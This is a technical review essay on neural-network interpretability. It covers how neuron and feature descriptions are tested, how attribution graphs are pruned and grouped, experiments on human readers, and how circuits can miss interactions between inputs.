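Arora and colleagues then examined one neuron circuit in detail. The task was to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The researchers kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens, except for 12 that they excluded by hand, which left 257. The neuron descriptions came from an earlier project in which a language model wrote 20 candidates for each neuron and a second model, trained to predict activations from a description, selected the best fit.

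The researchers picked out 23 of the 257 neurons that had particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Some neurons fit their group's name only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'", which matches "Austin" only in sound, if at all.

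They then tested the groups by multiplying each one's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups changed the model's first choice in the direction their names suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model give the capital of a different state. The "state" group had no such effect. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions.

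This is good evidence that the 23 neurons do roughly what their labels suggest. It doesn't extend to the other 234 neurons, which make up over nine tenths of the circuit. The researchers left those out because the descriptions of them were less helpful. Some may have a clear role that the automatic description missed. Others may do something general, such as marking the text as a question, and some may have no role that can be described briefly. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they want better descriptions and a principled way to group neurons.

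### What a description has to predict

Whether neurons count as readable depends heavily on the test. In 2023, as Cammarata recalls, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron of a one-layer model 0 out of 14 on its rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI that year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Three years later, Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, reported much better results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents run experiments on a neuron and write a description of it, then checked the description in several ways.

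In the detection test, a judge model was given a neuron's description and used to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time, but the test was easy because the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. If a neuron responds only to the *Titanic*, the description "ships" would pass, because random passages seldom mention any ship. Testing with passages about other ships would show that the description is too broad.

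A judge with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. Out of 100,000 passages, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. This matters less to someone reading a circuit, who already knows the neuron is active. But the description wouldn't be enough to find the passages in ordinary text where the neuron fires.

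The simulation test is more demanding. Tigges and colleagues ablate a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then put back activations that a judge has guessed, token by token, from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that the test could repair. This score measures how well the description captures the part of the neuron's activity that the model uses, but it covers only strong activations.

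For input synthesis, the judge used descriptions to write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. That would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarized existing examples well. The test shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron, though the neuron may also respond to other things.

### One main job per neuron

Cammarata reports that in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In current models, a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and Cammarata counts the two separately. If a neuron responded to Colorado when positive and to cookery when negative, it would count as two poles with one job each. Counting this way is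 sensible as long as the circuit also separates the signs, as the node names in the Texas circuit do.

The 90% also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata admits. The *Titanic* neuron also activates, more weakly, on stories of other voyages and on steam engines of the period. A reader could count these as separate jobs or as offshoots of the same one. Cammarata takes the second, more generous view because of how neurons seem to develop. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. That neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture at the end of training, but its history shows how the parts are connected.

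Knowing how a neuron developed its responses may not help someone reading a circuit much. The label "iy" leads the reader to a wrong prediction about "do it yourself", even if the neuron came to respond to that phrase by reasonable steps. A description that covers both "iy" and "do it yourself" helps, and a neuron with several related responses needs a longer description.

Tigges and colleagues try to settle the matter by looking at a neuron's function. They trace which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then group the cases into modes by the part the neuron plays in the computation, so texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and describe one that is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode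 for tornadoes.

Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, started with a neuron's output, the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream. They translated that vector into words with the J-lens, which estimates how a change at an intermediate layer would affect the text the model later produces. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most of the model.

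The words "at once" narrow the 1% figure considerably. The neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts passes, because "John" is one concept. "Adds John" correctly describes what that neuron does, but not when it does it, and a readable node needs both. The translation can also be wrong, because the J-lens averages over many token positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version works mostly by discarding the bad groups of positions.

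Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) introduced ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weights into several directions without running the model on any text. They observed that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values, so ROTATE looks for directions that maximise it. For example, a vector that raises one word's score by 10 and leaves 99 others unchanged has a kurtosis of 98, while a vector of the same length that raises 50 of those scores by 1 and lowers the other 50 by 1 has a kurtosis of 1. If ROTATE's directions are easier to name than the neurons they came from, a circuit that used them would be more readable and would have more nodes.

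### How many neurons, and on which texts

The autumn papers drew sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because labeling a neuron is only a small part of explaining what the model does with it.

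More specific objections came from people who reran or questioned the measurements. Tigges and colleagues had argued that neurons are sparse as well as describable. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, setting the weakest 92.2% of the measured activations to zero on each token made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total.

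| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so a low percentage can still leave a large number of neurons to read. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a good description, nobody could read them all for a single token. These counts cover everything the model does on a token, so they are compatible with a 200-neuron circuit for verb agreement.

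The choice of model may have helped too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Tigges and colleagues left out one expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under the same rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. The group also suspected that neurons in experts look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. If the same holds for the Qwen model, some of the apparent clarity comes from the router's sorting. The group hasn't checked this, and points out that routing in the Qwen model depends much less on what the token is.

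None of this tests whether the descriptions are right. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks which texts they were tested on. Researchers want explanations mainly for behaviour that nobody expected, and a description that works on ordinary documents may fail on a jailbreak, a string of random words or a pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. That is hard to do in the Texas example, where anyone who reads the question can guess that the model will say "Austin". The labels add something only when they predict the effect of an intervention or the model's answer to a question it gets wrong.

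### Readable features in an untrained network

Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text and couldn't do any task. Yet automated scoring rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers. This problem with features applies to most of the scores in this debate.

A random network still turns different words into different vectors, and those differences persist for several layers. An SAE trained on the vectors can find a direction that is active on the word "doctor" and nowhere else. "The word 'doctor'" is then an accurate description of that direction and would do very well in a detection test. But it describes a regularity in the text that the network preserves without using.

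A high rating therefore needs a baseline before it counts as evidence about what a model has learned. Marks and colleagues compared features with neurons in the same trained model, so their comparison can't show whether high ratings come from what the model learned or from the text and the SAE. If features from an untrained copy of Pythia had scored 55 with the same raters, training would explain only about 7 points of the agreement features' 62.3, and the rest would reflect the text and the SAE. The ratings may be stronger evidence than this example suggests, because the raters also saw how ablating a node changed the model's predictions, and in a random network those changes would look meaningless.

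Tests that intervene on the model are harder to pass by accident. An untrained network hasn't learned that Austin is the capital of Texas, so suppressing a group of its neurons couldn't make it name another state's capital instead. The simulation score is similarly hard to pass by accident, since a neuron has to contribute to good predictions before ablating it can damage them. The profession classifier test is easier, because even a random network represents "she" and "nurse" differently. A classifier trained on that network's activations could learn from both words, and ablating the features for gendered words might improve it too.

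A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), uses neuron labels to detect harmful text and change behaviour in trained models. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by the passages that activate them, their automatic descriptions and their J-lens readouts, without training anything. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods. So the labels were good enough for choosing neurons that had the intended effect, but somewhat less reliable for predicting when those neurons would be active.

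## When a larger graph is easier to read

Replacing a node that has several jobs with several nodes that have one job each usually makes a circuit larger. A search that penalizes every edge gives a circuit with more edges a worse score, even if people find it much easier to follow. Two small examples show how the change can help a reader. In the second, it also reduces the number of edges.

### One node with four causes

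Suppose a node is active whenever a text is about chess, taxes, Portugal or bees. The four topics are equally common and never occur together. The node has one edge in and one edge out, so this part of the graph has 2 edges.

A reader who sees that the node is active knows that one of the four topics has come up, but not which. The standard measure of this doubt is entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of cause *i*, given that the node is active. With four equally likely causes, H is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, so finding the topic would take two yes-or-no questions. A label listing all four topics would be accurate but leave the same uncertainty. If each topic has its own node, the graph has 8 edges and no uncertainty remains.

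Splitting the node helps less when the causes are unequal. If one topic accounts for 97% of cases and the other three for 1% each, H is only about 0.24 bits. A label that names only the main topic will usually be right for such a neuron, but in the remaining 3% of cases the reader will be confident and wrong. These errors are easy to overlook because the average is low. Researchers disagree about how many neurons are this lopsided.

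The doubt also matters only to someone who needs to know which topic activated the node. The node's single outgoing edge has the same effect on the output whichever topic came up, so the 2-edge graph is enough to predict that effect. If the four causes were four spellings of "Texas", few people would want four nodes. But if the node makes a model refuse a request, and only one of the four topics is dangerous, a reader needs to know which one caused the refusal.

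### Three features in two neurons

The second example uses superposition. A network keeps track of three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each of which is 1 when present and 0 when absent. They usually occur one at a time. The network stores them in two neurons:

n₁ = x₁ + x₂

n₂ = x₂ + x₃

The next layer recovers them with the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

y₁ = ReLU(n₁ − n₂)

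y₂ = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

y₃ = ReLU(n₂ − n₁)

Each output depends on both neurons, so this readout takes 2 nodes and 6 edges. Redrawing the graph with one node per feature gives 3 nodes and 3 edges, because each output then needs only one edge. The redrawn graph is larger by node count but smaller by edge count. If a feature were spread over fifty neurons, redrawing could reduce both counts, since one node would replace fifty.

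| Features present | n₁, n₂ | Network's outputs (y₁, y₂, y₃) | Clean graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| x₂ | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| x₃ | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 2, 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1, 2 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |

The clean graph predicts the output correctly whenever one feature is present, but not when two are. In the last row, which is the worst case, x₁ and x₃ occur together and the network outputs x₂, which is absent. The clean graph does not show that this could happen. The neurons and their six edges explain it, because x₁ and x₃ together produce the same pair of activations as x₂ alone.

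An ordinary test would probably miss the error. If each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about 3 inputs out of 10,000. A sparse autoencoder could not distinguish the two cases, because its input is (1, 1) in both. If it had learned to treat (1, 1) as x₂, its x₂ feature would correctly predict the network's output in the last row, but the label would describe the text incorrectly.

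### What experiments with readers found

Several researchers have tested whether people find shorter explanations easier, using models much simpler than neural networks. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes two properties that help in comparing their results. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Splitting the node with four causes makes the graph more decomposable but also gives the reader more to work through.

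Lipton argues that a deep decision tree, a long list of rules or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though each part is easy to explain. A large model can also need little work for one prediction. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested simulation directly in experiments with 3,800 participants. People saw eight facts about a New York apartment, such as its floor area and number of bathrooms, and a linear model that predicted its price. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see how much weight it gave to each. Every version made the same predictions for typical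 apartments, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who could see the workings of the two-input model guessed its predictions best, while those who could see the workings of the eight-input model did worst, behind even people who saw no workings. The researchers had predicted the first result but noticed the second only afterwards, though it appeared in both experiments where they looked for it. Each of the eight weights was clear, so the difficulty was in combining them.

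Seeing the model's weights also made it harder for people to notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. In a later experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments nearly eliminated the difference, which suggests that the weights had distracted people.

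Shorter explanations don't help with every task. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) found no evidence that the number of features in an explanation made any difference when people tried to tell which model was more accurate.

In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the number of new concepts separately from the length. Participants read sets of rules about which foods an alien would like, or which medicines would treat it, and answered questions by applying them. Because the rules were about aliens, nobody could rely on what they already knew. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not seem distracted. The table gives the average change in the time people took to reach a correct answer.

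| Change to the rules | Foods | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 seconds | +1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | +1.6 seconds | +2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | +5.9 seconds | +6.0 seconds |
| Concepts written out in the rules instead of named | −7.9 seconds | −13.0 seconds |

Each new concept added five or six times as much time as each new line. The evidence for the effect of concepts was also stronger, since the effect of length passed the researchers' strict significance test in only one of the two settings. Accuracy showed no clear trend, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed.

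In the named version (the last row), a separate line defined each concept and the rules then used its name. The researchers expected this to be faster, but it was slower, perhaps partly because of its length. According to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, each set had four lines plus one for every named concept. Naming therefore added three lines on average, which would account for about three seconds.

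Every labelled node in a circuit is a named concept of this kind, so these results suggest that adding even clean nodes takes the reader more effort. They may overstate that effort for an expert, though. Each question was about a different alien, and participants had no time to get used to a concept, whereas a researcher who has seen a "say a capital" node in fifty graphs no longer has to work out what it means. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiarity changes the result. They also cite studies in which larger models were easier to understand, and one in which more complete explanations of a recommendation system helped people form an accurate picture of how it worked.

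None of these experiments used neural circuits, which could differ from lists of rules in several ways that affect readers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) proposes treating the kind of unit in an explanation, the number of units, their organisation and their interactions as separate factors. An experiment could give people circuits that differ in one of these factors and ask them to predict the model's behaviour. There seems to be no published study of this kind. Marks and colleagues asked people to rate single nodes, and recent studies of whole graphs have mostly used language models as judges.

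### Attribution graphs before and after pruning

Researchers at Anthropic have the most experience reading large graphs with mostly readable nodes. In March 2025 they introduced attribution graphs, each of which explains a model's next token for a single prompt. An attribution graph is more like one path through Lipton's decision tree than the whole tree.

The nodes come from a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs instead of its own input. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* is

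A = aₛ · w

where *aₛ* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the weight between the two on this prompt. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, an exact sum because the method holds attention patterns and some other nonlinear steps fixed. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and an average of 235 are active on each token. A ten-token prompt would therefore have about 2,350 active features, and edges could connect up to 2.8 million pairs of them. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can have millions of edges.

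Pruning the graph involves estimating how much each node influences the output along all paths, then removing the weakest nodes and edges. With the default settings, this typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and causes a 20% reduction in the share of the behaviour that the graph explains. Results are given for four settings on one prompt, in which a smaller model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from errors and pruned nodes.

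| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, while removing the last 28 lowers it by 0.12, so a node in the last group matters about ten times as much on average. There is no obvious place to stop pruning. Many pruned graphs are far larger than these, often with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which the researchers consider too much to interpret at once.

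Fewer steps can make a graph easier to follow, whatever its total size. On one analogy about capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven steps in which every feature stood for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer, leaving much less to read. But only the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other from layer to layer. If the model works that way, the shorter graph leaves out part of the mechanism.

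### Grouping by hand

After pruning, researchers group related nodes into supernodes and draw a simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which the model abbreviates an invented name, "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to the word "Digital", each in different contexts or capitalisations. The acronym depends only on the word starting with D, and all three features connect to the same later nodes. Merging them makes it less clear which feature was active, but the difference doesn't matter for this prompt.

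The right grouping depends on the prompt. A feature for Texas law can belong in a "Texas" group when the question is about Austin, but its legal meaning would matter in another text. The "Michael Jordan" group includes a polysemantic feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers tried to group features automatically, but because of such cases they found no method that covered everything they needed.

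Using more and finer features can create this problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Each may well have an accurate label, such as "say 'during' after a date", but the reader wants to know about "say 'during'" in general and has to combine several features to understand it.

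Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used supernodes to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their diagram has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. As a test, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They chose the supernodes before measuring the effects of such changes, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the results.

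That example is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues informally estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They built the method and know its interface well, so a newcomer might do worse. When the method works, they say, a trained person can often spot the main mechanisms in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting further tests.

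Size is only one reason for the failures. One prompt disguised a request for malware with odd capitals. Nearly all the graph's nodes on the disguised text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Other graphs missed the important step because it took place in the attention heads.

The successes are also less complete than they look in the diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour the hand-drawn diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull nodes such as "this is a math problem". The completeness scores above therefore apply to the pruned graphs, which are much larger than the diagrams people read. The main evidence for the diagrams comes from interventions like the one with California.

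### Grouping by machine

Grouping nodes is slow, and researchers have started to automate it. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is free software that produces attribution graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Users can choose how much to prune, but they still have to label and group the nodes by hand.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced *ADAG*, a system that does both. They applied it to circuits of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including circuits for the question about Dallas. For each neuron and prompt, ADAG first computes how much each word in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, an approach that can miss influences from far back in a text. Beyond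 the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were often not enough to explain why a neuron was active.

ADAG then measures how similar two neurons are in each respect. If *a* is the similarity of their inputs and *b* the similarity of their effects, the combined score is

2ab / (a + b)

with negative similarities set to zero. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words, so *a* is 0.9, but have quite different effects, so *b* is 0.1. An ordinary average would be 0.5, while this formula gives 0.18. The system therefore tends to put them in different groups, which makes sense because a group that pushes the output in opposite directions would be hard to describe. A clustering algorithm forms the groups, though a person still chooses how many there should be.

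Finally, one language model generates descriptions of each group, and another uses them to predict the group's numbers. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers, and ADAG keeps the description with the highest score. The researchers scored human and machine descriptions the same way for eight groups from the capitals task. On the words that activate a group, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.78 for human descriptions and 0.77 for machine descriptions. On a group's effects, machine descriptions scored 0.81 and human descriptions 0.65.

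The second result is less impressive than it looks because ADAG selects its descriptions by the same score that the comparison uses, while people wrote theirs for human readers. A description can help a language model predict numbers without helping a person understand the circuit. The groups are also not sharply separated. They scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means a typical neuron fits its own group no better than the next closest one. Still, Arora and colleagues recovered the main steps of the capitals circuit without human interpretation. They also found groups responsible for a jailbreak that makes Llama give harmful medical advice, and could change the model's behaviour by intervening on them.

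Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler method. They gave GPT-5 mini the descriptions of a graph's features and asked it to sort the features into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of up to 80 nodes and 60 cents for one of about 585. They compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read the description of a group and tried to pick, from ten features, the one that belonged to it.

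| Who grouped the features | Features grouped | Groups | Correct picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 6.6 | 67% |
| GPT-5 mini, 50 strongest features | 27 | 7.1 | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini, whole graph | 208 | 8.3 | 93% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22% |

The test favours GPT-5 mini because it sorted features by their descriptions, and the judge saw only descriptions too. People may have grouped features by their role in the graph, as Ameisen and colleagues did with "Digital". On another test, where the judge had to recognise texts that activate a group, people scored 82% and GPT-5 mini 83% on the whole graph.

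Going from the 50 strongest features to the whole graph added about 180 features but only one group. The diagram can therefore have about eight boxes whether the graph is small or large, although on the largest graphs each box contains an average of 26 features. In a 585-node graph, about two thirds of the features belong to no group.

Patel and colleagues found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. But their method doesn't use the edges to form groups, and on arithmetic problems its labels were too coarse to capture the structure already known from other research. The groups help a reader find the parts faster, but the reader still has to work out how the parts combine.

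### Too large even when every node is clear

The times that Lage and colleagues measured give a rough idea of how long a large graph takes to read. At six seconds per concept, 300 labelled nodes would take half an hour, and at one second each, 20,000 edges would take another five and a half hours. These times come from lists of rules about aliens, not neural circuits, so the true figures could be very different. But a researcher who understands a graph of that size in one or two hours has almost certainly skipped most of the edges.

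A reader can safely skip most of a graph if a few paths account for nearly all of the output. Suppose instead that a graph has 101 nodes, each with a perfect label and one edge to the output. Fifty-one push towards "yes" and 50 towards "no", all equally strongly, so the output is "yes". The general rule is simple, since the output is whichever answer more nodes push towards. But there is no short explanation of why the output was "yes" in this case. No node matters more than any other, and removing any two of the 51 reverses the result. A pruned graph with 27 nodes would be an arbitrary selection, even though every label in it was right.

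Supernodes could help if the 101 nodes fell into a few natural groups, such as 40 that all respond to praise. If every node responds to something different, grouping them in a box labelled "reasons for yes" makes the diagram smaller, but the reader learns only which way those nodes push the answer. Real graphs lie between these cases. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is how complex the mechanisms behind even simple responses are, and they think only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe those mechanisms faithfully.

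Reading one graph may also not help much with reading the next. The twelve prompts that ended in "during" shared no single "say 'during'" feature, so someone who had learned the labels in one graph would find different nodes in another. Grouping nodes makes the diagrams look alike, but someone has to check each time that the groups do the same thing.

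## Readable nodes joined by interactions that are not

Even with a correct label for every group in a diagram, a reader still needs to know how each node combines its inputs. Suppose two arrows lead to a box labelled "refuse", one from "asks about a medicine" and one from "asks about a dose". The model might refuse when at least one topic is present, only when both are, or when exactly one is. These rules would lead to different behavior on new prompts, but the diagram looks the same for all three.

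### How many rules fit one diagram

A node with *n* on-or-off inputs has 2ⁿ possible input combinations. If its output can also be on or off for each combination, the node could follow any of 2^(2ⁿ) rules, which is 16 rules for two inputs and 65,536 for four.

If we know that two inputs both affect the output and that neither ever lowers it, the only possible rules are AND and OR. With four such inputs, 114 rules are possible. A node that adds up its weighted inputs and becomes active above a threshold, as a simple neuron does, can follow only 1,882 of the 65,536 rules for four inputs. Anyone who knows its weights and threshold can work out which rule it follows.

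Ameisen and colleagues used the limits of such nodes to explain part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. No single feature can be active for 1+4 and 2+3 without also being active for 1+3 or 2+4, because both pairs of sums contain the same four numbers and so supply the same total input. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore depends on earlier features for particular combinations. One of these earlier features responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The researchers first labelled it "sum ends in 5" because a number ending in 5 came next in the texts they looked at. They had described the result correctly but mistaken the feature's place in the calculation.

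### Two named inputs and an exclusive-or

Let *a* be 1 if a film review contains "not" and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be 1 if its adjective is "bad" and 0 if it is "good". The output *f* is 1 when the review is negative, which is the case for "bad" and "not good" but not for "good" or "not bad". This is the exclusive-or function:

f = a + b − 2ab

Both inputs have perfect labels. The slope of *f* with respect to *a* is 1 − 2b, so it is +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and it averages zero over the four possible reviews. A search that averages signed slopes would therefore delete the edge from "not", although adding or removing "not" always changes the answer. The search would keep the edge if it averaged absolute values or measured the margin for the right answer, which falls whenever *a* changes. But if it scores effects on an intermediate node, there may be no right answer to compare with.

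Ablation can mislead too. The table starts with both inputs on and sets one or both to zero.

| Rule | Nothing ablated | *a* ablated | *b* ablated | Both ablated | Slope for *a* at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With both inputs on, ablating *a* alone changes the output of exclusive-or from 0 to 1, while ablating both inputs leaves it at 0. A researcher who ablated the two only as a group would conclude that they do nothing. Ablating one input has the same effect on AND as on the sum, so distinguishing them requires ablating both. For OR, neither the slope nor any single ablation shows an effect.

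Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose a way to tell three of these rules apart. They run one search that starts from the original prompt and corrupts edges, and another that starts from the corrupted prompt and restores them. The first finds all the edges of an AND, the second finds all the edges of an OR, and both find the edges of a sum. Most circuit searches only corrupt edges. A greedy search of this kind keeps only some of an OR's edges, because the last one becomes necessary once the others are gone. One that uses gradient estimates finds none of them. In the models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for one function, and AND gates often joined different functions that the task needed.

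Exclusive-or is not one of their three types. Changing either input flips its output whatever the other input is, so both searches would find both edges, and the method would classify them as a sum. Testing every combination of inputs would identify the interaction, but that takes 2ⁿ runs for n inputs, or over a million for 20.

### Better slopes and the missing pairs

Recent work has made gradient estimates more accurate. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change. In three model families, the curvature of that response was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction measures how the slope changes as the component moves from its original value to its corrupted value. Splitting the move into five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on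 Llama 3.1 8B.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) relies on a pattern in attribution patching's errors. In a small example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and each component tended to be wrong in the same direction on different prompts. Measuring a few effects exactly therefore helps to correct the rest. This reduced the error by up to 26% on single prompts and by 75% to 79% for effects averaged over many factual prompts.

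Both methods estimate the effect of changing one component alone. In the exclusive-or example, that estimate is exact because *f* is linear in *a* when *b* is fixed. At *a* = *b* = 1, each single ablation raises the output by 1. Adding the two effects predicts a rise of 2 from ablating both, but the actual change is 0. The difference of −2 comes from the term −2*ab*, which depends on both components.

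Zhang and Wang leave out interaction terms because the work of measuring them grows with the square of the number of components. The 257-neuron Texas circuit has 32,896 pairs. Zhang and colleagues also warn that accurate estimates of each component's effect do not make a circuit faithful when many components change together. One way to score pairs is to apply an attribution method twice, as *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) does for a model's inputs. The pair scores add up to the ordinary attribution scores, but interactions among three inputs require applying the method a third time.

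### What an edge weight holds fixed

Most graphs of features or neurons don't include terms for pairs at all. As in the attribution graphs, each edge is the source's activation times a slope, and the edges add up only because the method freezes the nonlinear steps between nodes at their values for one prompt. In the neuron circuits of Arora and colleagues, there are three of these steps:

| Step in the model | What it does | What the method holds fixed |
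|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divides a vector by its typical size | The size it divides by |
| Gate in the MLP | Multiplies *x* by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 | σ(x) |
| Attention | Takes a weighted average over earlier positions | The weights |

A graph that freezes the normalisation denominator can leave out interactions between coordinates. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of 3.54, and dividing by it turns the first coordinate into 0.85. If the second coordinate is set to zero, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the first coordinate becomes 1.41. The frozen graph has no edge for this effect because it keeps the denominator at 3.54.

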